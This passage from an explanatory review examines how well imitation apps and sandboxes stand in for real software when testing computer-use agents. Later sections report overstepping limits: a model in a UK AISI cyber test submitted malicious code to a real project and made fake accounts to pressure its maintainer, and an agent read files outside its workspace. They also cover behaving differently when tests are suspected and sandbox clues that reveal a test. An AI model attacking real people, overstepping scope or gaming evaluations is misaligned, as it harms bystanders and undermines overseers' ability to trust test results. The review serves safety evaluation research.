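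Success rates in the generated apps were close to those in the real ones, two to seven points higher. The true difference may be larger, because Cao and colleagues kept apps that had failed GUI-Genesis's automatic checks, and any faulty apps among the 149 would have lowered the success rates in the generated apps.

The grading method affected success rates much more than the move to real apps did. In the generated apps, the untrained version's success rate was 38.9% when graded by a program check and 63.8% when graded by a model judge. The version trained on real apps also got 63.8% from the model judge, so the judge's scores did not show the improvement from training.

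### What carries over from invented screens

Each app in *GUI Exploration Lab* is a tree of pages connected by icons and doesn't copy any real product. The task is to get from one page to another. The researchers chose unusual icons and named them at random so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about apps. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in these apps, then tested it on 1,569 single steps from collections of real screens.

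| Action | Steps | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the task finished | 230 | 96.1% |
| Type text | 129 | 92.2% |
| Click | 971 | 64.1% |
| Scroll | 8 | 62.5% |
| Wait | 231 | 42.9% |

The agent did better at typing than at clicking on real software, but this is weak evidence that an imitation's look, which guides clicking, matters more than how it responds to typing. The training involved no typing, so that skill most likely came from the original model. Clicking is also harder, since the agent has to find the right spot on a crowded screen. The researchers don't report how the original model did on the same steps, so the table doesn't show whether training in invented apps helped with clicking.

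The researchers learned more by changing the invented apps after training. The next table gives the results for the version trained through repeated interaction.

| Change to the invented app | Accuracy on all tasks | Accuracy on routes of several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 52.4% |
| Extra icons | 44.6% | 27.1% |
| Icons in different places | 42.8% | 20.7% |
| Different icon pictures | 34.2% | 7.5% |
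| Different icon names | 32.7% | 6.7% |

Moving the icons hurt the model's performance less than redrawing or renaming them, probably because the model had memorised which icon leads where. If agents remember real apps in the same way, a replica with the right icons in slightly wrong places would be a better test than one with a perfect layout and redrawn icons. Wu and colleagues note that some app-specific icons in MobileGym look different from those in the real apps, and warn that tasks that depend on recognising an exact icon may not carry over as well.

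The researchers also trained models further on 24,000 samples from real apps and tested them on AndroidWorld, which uses real open-source apps. A model trained only on the real samples completed 14 of the 116 tasks, while one that had first trained in the invented apps completed 18. The comparison is fair because both models had the same real data, but four tasks is a small difference, and both models failed most of the tasks.

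### Whether agents keep their order

To check whether ScaleWoB ranks agents correctly, Liu and colleagues tested five agents on 20 tasks in 17 real apps, similar to the generated ones, and had people judge the results. The agents ranked in the same order as on ScaleWoB. The next table compares their ScaleWoB scores with their reported scores on AndroidWorld.

| Agent | ScaleWoB, all tasks | ScaleWoB, tasks without a structured answer | AndroidWorld |
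|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 42.5% | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 45.3% | Above 69.7% (the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 29.6% | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| MAI-UI | 19.6% | 31.8% | 70.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 9.2% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

If the agents' ranking on ScaleWoB were unrelated to their ranking on real apps, the two rankings of the five agents would match once in 120 times. The agreement is good evidence that ScaleWoB separates strong agents from weak ones, but much weaker evidence about agents with similar success rates. If the true success rates of Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro on real apps were 42.5% and 38.8%, a test with 20 tasks would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

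The real tasks are also fairly safe ones, such as liking a post, finding a bus route or comparing 15 hotels. None involves sending a message or spending money.

The agents rank very differently on AndroidWorld, although its apps are real too. GUI-Owl-1.5 comes first there and last on ScaleWoB. Four of the agents have their own AndroidWorld scores, which makes six pairs to compare. Four pairs are in the opposite order on the two benchmarks, one is in the same order, and one is tied on AndroidWorld. The AndroidWorld scores all fall within eight points, so their order isn't very reliable. Even so, the same agents can rank differently on two sets of real apps, and an imitation can't match both rankings.

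### Websites and desktop programs

Yuan and colleagues did not compare how agents perform on matching tasks on real websites and on WebForge's generated ones, and they say a formal study was beyond the scope of their paper. They name three differences that could matter: the generated sites have no server, professional designers did not make them, and a generated shop has at most hundreds of products instead of millions.

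As evidence that results transfer, WebForge compares its model ranking with that of the Browser Use Benchmark, a separate set of 100 hard tasks. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then an OpenAI model. But the OpenAI model was GPT-5.2 on WebForge and GPT-5 on the other benchmark, and three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six.

Rankings can also change with the type of task within WebForge. Gemini 3 Pro led overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on content moderation (70.4% to 67.2%) and Gemini 3 Flash did better on managing online platforms (74.0% to 71.0%). Each lead is about four tasks, so both may be due to chance.

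In results from different research groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better than the model behind OpenAI's Operator on REAL's replicas, but Operator led by five points on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web. This reversal may mean that results on replicas don't transfer to live sites. However, the two benchmarks also have different tasks, and REAL's unusual way of ending a task may have lowered the OpenAI model's score.

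Training can also fail to transfer. When Pandya and colleagues trained a model on shallow imitations, it got worse on live websites. This test was more direct because they measured the same model on live sites before and after training.

*RecreationWorld* has the closest comparison of desktop programs with their copies, but its scripted tests didn't measure whether a computer-use agent would do equally well in both. The question is less pressing for desktop programs, because a tester can often install the original in a virtual machine.

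### Paired trials in robotics

Robotics researchers have worked on this problem for longer, because robots are slow and expensive to test. They call the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world the sim-to-real gap. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other machines, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a success in the simulator holds on the robot. It adds that papers in the field also rarely report cost, variance, the judge's error rate or whether the agent can see the judge.

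Some robotics groups do run paired trials, in which the same control programs attempt matching tasks in a simulator and on a robot. SIMPLER (2024), a set of simulated copies of real robot test set-ups, compares the results in two ways. One is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. The other measures how serious the errors in the ranking are. For two programs i and j with real success rates rᵢ and rⱼ, the error is

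|rᵢ − rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if it doesn't

The researchers average each program's largest error over all programs. Swapping two programs with real success rates of 50% and 80% therefore counts much more than swapping two with rates of 50% and 52%. By this measure, the reversal of Operator and Claude is an error of only five points.

Paired trials can also correct a simulator's score. SureSim (2025), a method for evaluating robots, combines many simulated trials with a few paired ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is

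estimated real rate = simulated rate on all tasks + average of (real result − simulated result) on the paired tasks

Suppose an agent completes 70% of 500 tasks in a simulated phone. The tester picks 50 of the tasks at random and repeats them on a real phone. The agent completes 60% of those 50 on the real phone, compared with 68% in the simulator, a drop of 8 percentage points. Subtracting that drop from 70% gives an estimate of 62% for all 500 tasks on a real phone.

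The estimate is more precise when the simulator and phone results match on most individual tasks. If they differ on six of the 50 tasks, the estimate's margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 14 points for the 50 phone attempts alone.

A paired trial for computer-use agents would need five things:

- **Matching starting data.** For the payment task, the real account must hold 180 dollars and have a contact called Alice.
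- **A random choice of tasks,** made without looking at how agents did on each one in the imitation. If the tester samples some groups of tasks more heavily than others, the calculation has to take that into account.
- **Several agents from different developers,** since versions of one model can't show whether the ranking holds in general.
- **The same grading on both sides.** Otherwise, the result mixes the difference between the applications with the difference between the judges.
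- **Enough tasks.** If the imitation and the original gave different results on a fifth of tasks, a tester would need about 150 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in success rates.

None of the studies above has all five. GUI-Genesis comes closest, with 149 matching requests, but its four agents are versions of one model, and people judged one side while programs judged the other.

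The eight tasks that Wu and colleagues dropped show that the starting data are the hardest part for commercial services. Open-source and desktop programs are easier, because the tester can load the same files into the original and the copy. The applications in *RecreationWorld* would be a good place to start, since the researchers already have the originals, the copies and tests that run on both.

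Grading is also a problem in robotics. Li and colleagues report results from FailBench, which tests how well models judge whether a robot succeeded. The best of 13 judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing would score 0.5. In another study they cite, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success condition that the robot's instructions either didn't mention or contradicted.

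### Gaps that a better copy would not close

An imitation could pass a paired trial and still be a poor guide to how useful an agent is at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model fully met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

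The tasks and the grading are a more likely cause of this 17-point gap than imitated software. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. A benchmark task such as "add up column B" doesn't test for these weaknesses, whether the agent uses a real spreadsheet program or a perfect copy. A grading script that checks the total also wouldn't detect a poor choice of what to calculate.

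Epoch AI's tasks come from one research organisation, so the gap between the two models could be smaller or reversed in another kind of work. To predict performance in a particular office, a benchmark designer would probably learn more by collecting that office's tasks and asking its staff to grade the results than by making the test applications look more like the real ones.

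## Whether models behave differently in an application that looks artificial

Obvious signs that an app is fake do little harm to a test of skill, as long as the agent tries its best. To send money in a copied payment app, it still has to find the recipient, enter the amount and tap Confirm. The signs matter more in a test of conduct, which measures whether an agent does harm, refuses, or asks before acting. An agent that thinks the app is a test may confirm a payment that it would have questioned in a real account, or the reverse.

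Tests of how computer-use agents behave often run in the kinds of application described above. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests web agents in WebArena and phone agents in AndroidLab, which has nine apps on an Android emulator. *OSGuard* (2026) gives agents harmless requests and checks whether the agents can complete them without breaking additional safety rules.

Many imitations contain clues that they are artificial, which an agent could notice. Examples are Staynb's name, AppSim-Bench's "page under development" notices and MobileGym's AnswerSheet app. People can often tell a copy from the real app.

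*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model with this ability won't necessarily think about tests during a task, or act differently if it does. If it does act differently, the test can make its behavior look better or worse than it would be in real use. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

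The rate of misconduct that a tester measures is

m = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

Here a is the share of attempts in which the agent suspects a test, m₁ is its rate of misconduct in those attempts, and m₂ is its rate in the others. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80% of attempts in a sandbox and 1% in ordinary use. If it makes unapproved payments in 2% of attempts when suspicious and 20% otherwise, the tester will measure a rate of 5.6% in the sandbox, while the rate in ordinary use is 19.8%. If it instead makes them in 20% of attempts when suspicious and 2% otherwise, the tester will measure 16.4%, while the rate in ordinary use is 2.2%.

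### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks that it may be in one. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. This method gives a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

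Researchers can also ask a model directly whether an interaction looks like a test. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, including whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

An AUROC summarises each model's scores as the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

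These results depend partly on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, and the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores on real-use transcripts. Only about a third of the transcripts show agents at work, and the real-use ones are mostly coding sessions, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent would recognise a copied app from screenshots. A direct question can also give the model an idea it didn't have during the task.

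The third method examines the model's internal values. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, which adds up these values using learned weights. The probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. This shows that the internal values contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the model uses that information.

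Researchers can check whether a model uses an internal pattern associated with tests by strengthening or weakening that pattern and running the task again, a technique called steering. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that steering can change the signs of awareness. It also warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

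### Whether suspicion changes conduct

The evidence is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced models' covert actions, and removing it increased them. Li and colleagues also cite several groups that changed safety-related behaviour by steering.

However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated awareness of being evaluated had a limited effect on their behaviour. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who measured the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. This difference, called the compliance gap, was above 1% in only five of 25 models.

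*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) pairs ordinary test scenarios with more realistic versions. The researchers read the pairs in which misconduct rose most for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In the ordinary versions, the simulated user typically announced a harmful purpose and the model refused, whereas the realistic versions presented the harmful part as routine professional work. In one realistic version, a law firm partner dismissed the model's objection, and the model then drafted entries on grounds that it had called legally unsound in its own memo.

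GPT-5.5 behaved better in some of the realistic versions, so realism doesn't always make models look worse. The comparison also changes both the request and the clues that the model is in a test. A model may go along with a disguised request because the harm is harder to see, even if it never wonders whether it is being tested. A cleaner experiment would keep the request the same and change only the clues, for example by putting Airbnb's name on Staynb.

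### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

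Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked them because it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at the institute:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
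2. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and one put the maintainer outside the authorised targets.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model wrote all the responses, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

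With about four clarifications about the target, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But the clarifications had no detectable effect on how often it attacked, and with all 16 it continued in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

Many of the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers have. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the model came out in June 2026. In about 1%, it took agreement between independent sources as a sign of a well-made simulation. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training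 favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task.

More realism would not have solved this problem, because the original incident took place on the real internet and the model still described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, and recommend treating misconduct in a sandbox as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

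The experiment doesn't show that an application's appearance is irrelevant, because the researchers changed the text of a summary, not the look of a program, and every version used simulated responses. Mythos 5 may have disbelieved the clarifications, although in only 9% of runs did it mention that tool results might be simulated. Hacking exercises also often include invented people and networks, which a model has less reason to expect in a payment app.

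### Why newer models' better conduct is hard to interpret

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
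|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached the model's limit on text length before finishing.

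Mythos 5 attacked most often but rarely stated that the results were fabricated, so disbelief in the results can't explain most of its attacks, though it could explain more of GPT-6 Astra's.

Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much better at recognising a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that its conduct was being tested, and identified this purpose in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

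Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that a copied app could prompt. A model may be more willing to send money if it thinks the money is fake, but less willing if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Making the copy more realistic could weaken both beliefs, so the measured rate of misconduct could rise or fall.

### MobileGym's payments and deletions

Wu and colleagues tested agents on 14 high-risk tasks in MobileGym's simulated phone. Seven are payments, and the other seven are actions such as closing an account, transferring a large sum or deleting many items at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 64.3% of the payments and 71.4% of the other tasks, which would be 9 and 10 successes in 14 attempts if it tried each task twice. The smaller open models trained to operate screens completed at most 10.7% of the payments.

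Wu and colleagues found that neither the leading models nor the smaller ones explicitly refused any tasks. The smaller models tried the tasks but mostly failed. They conclude that leading models carry out irreversible operations with "no intrinsic caution gating", meaning nothing in the model makes it stop and check first.

Gemini may instead have recognised that it was in a harmless simulation. MobileGym differs visibly from a real phone, and an agent that noticed this would have no reason to protect the money. The success rates fit both explanations. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model reacts to signs of a test, its behaviour in the test can't show whether it is responding to a superficial quirk or pursuing different aims in tests and in real use.

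Gemini may also simply have done what the user asked. Refusing to send Alice 50 dollars would be a failure if the user wanted to pay her. A careful agent would ask for confirmation if something looked wrong, such as an unusually large amount or two contacts called Alice. So the lack of refusals is weak evidence of recklessness, even if Gemini believed the phone was real.

A tester could better distinguish between these explanations by adding a warning sign to half the tasks and checking whether the agent's reasoning mentions suspecting a test. They could also repeat a few payments on a real phone, sending small sums between two of their own accounts.

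When an agent asks for permission, the test also needs to give a realistic answer. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten simulated hacking exercises that had most often led to misconduct in early testing. GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It received an automatic message to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. A person would probably have refused, so an unrealistic user can distort a test of conduct even if the application is perfectly realistic.

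The instructions also affected behavior. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, GPT-6 Astra's most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Testers should therefore keep the instructions identical when they compare a copy with the real application.

### Making a sandbox more convincing

Testing on real services would remove much of the doubt about whether the agent took the situation seriously. But the tester could only find out whether an agent would empty a real account or attack a real person by letting it do so. The July incident shows how testing with access to real services can go wrong. According to Anthropic, UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. To test for serious harm, testers have to use a sandbox and make it as convincing as they can.

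*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) shows that small details can reveal to an agent that its environment is simulated. In early experiments, agents responsible for a simulated crew noticed placeholder names, and one recognised the simulation software from its sensor names and the way it reported data. Another read files outside its workspace, found the planned attack labelled as test material, and refused it. The researchers removed these clues and made simulated time advance slightly with each action.

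After these corrections, words such as "simulation" appeared in the agents' reports in only three of 672 episodes, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of the three. This is encouraging, but it covers only what the agents wrote in their reports.

GPT-6 Astra was harder to convince that the simulated results were real. The AI model simulating the computer often got certain details wrong, so Souly and colleagues gave it tools to calculate them and more opportunities to go back and correct mistakes that the agent had noticed. GPT-6 Astra still usually stated that the results were fabricated. Some of its objections were correct, such as a bug it found in a simulated CAPTCHA, and better simulation can remove errors like that. Other objections were false, and better simulation can't prevent those. In one case, GPT-6 Astra counted 63 characters in a file fingerprint that had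 the correct 64, and called the fingerprint synthetic.

Agents that can run commands can also look for clues in more places. An April 2026 entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that works only from screenshots and taps can't search the computer like this, so a realistic screen may be enough to convince it. It may still follow a link that leads nowhere, though Google's Mirror Dimension, with its thousands of sites, could reduce this problem.

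Testers can also discard attempts in which the agent says it suspects a test. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that handle email, after using AI models to check each environment for realism, and acknowledges that agents may still have suspicions they don't write down. Discarding attempts can also bias the results. If an agent looks for signs of a test mainly when a request seems harmful, the discarded attempts will include many in which it noticed the harm, and the remaining ones will make it look less careful than it is. Testers should therefore report the rate of misconduct both with and without the discarded attempts.
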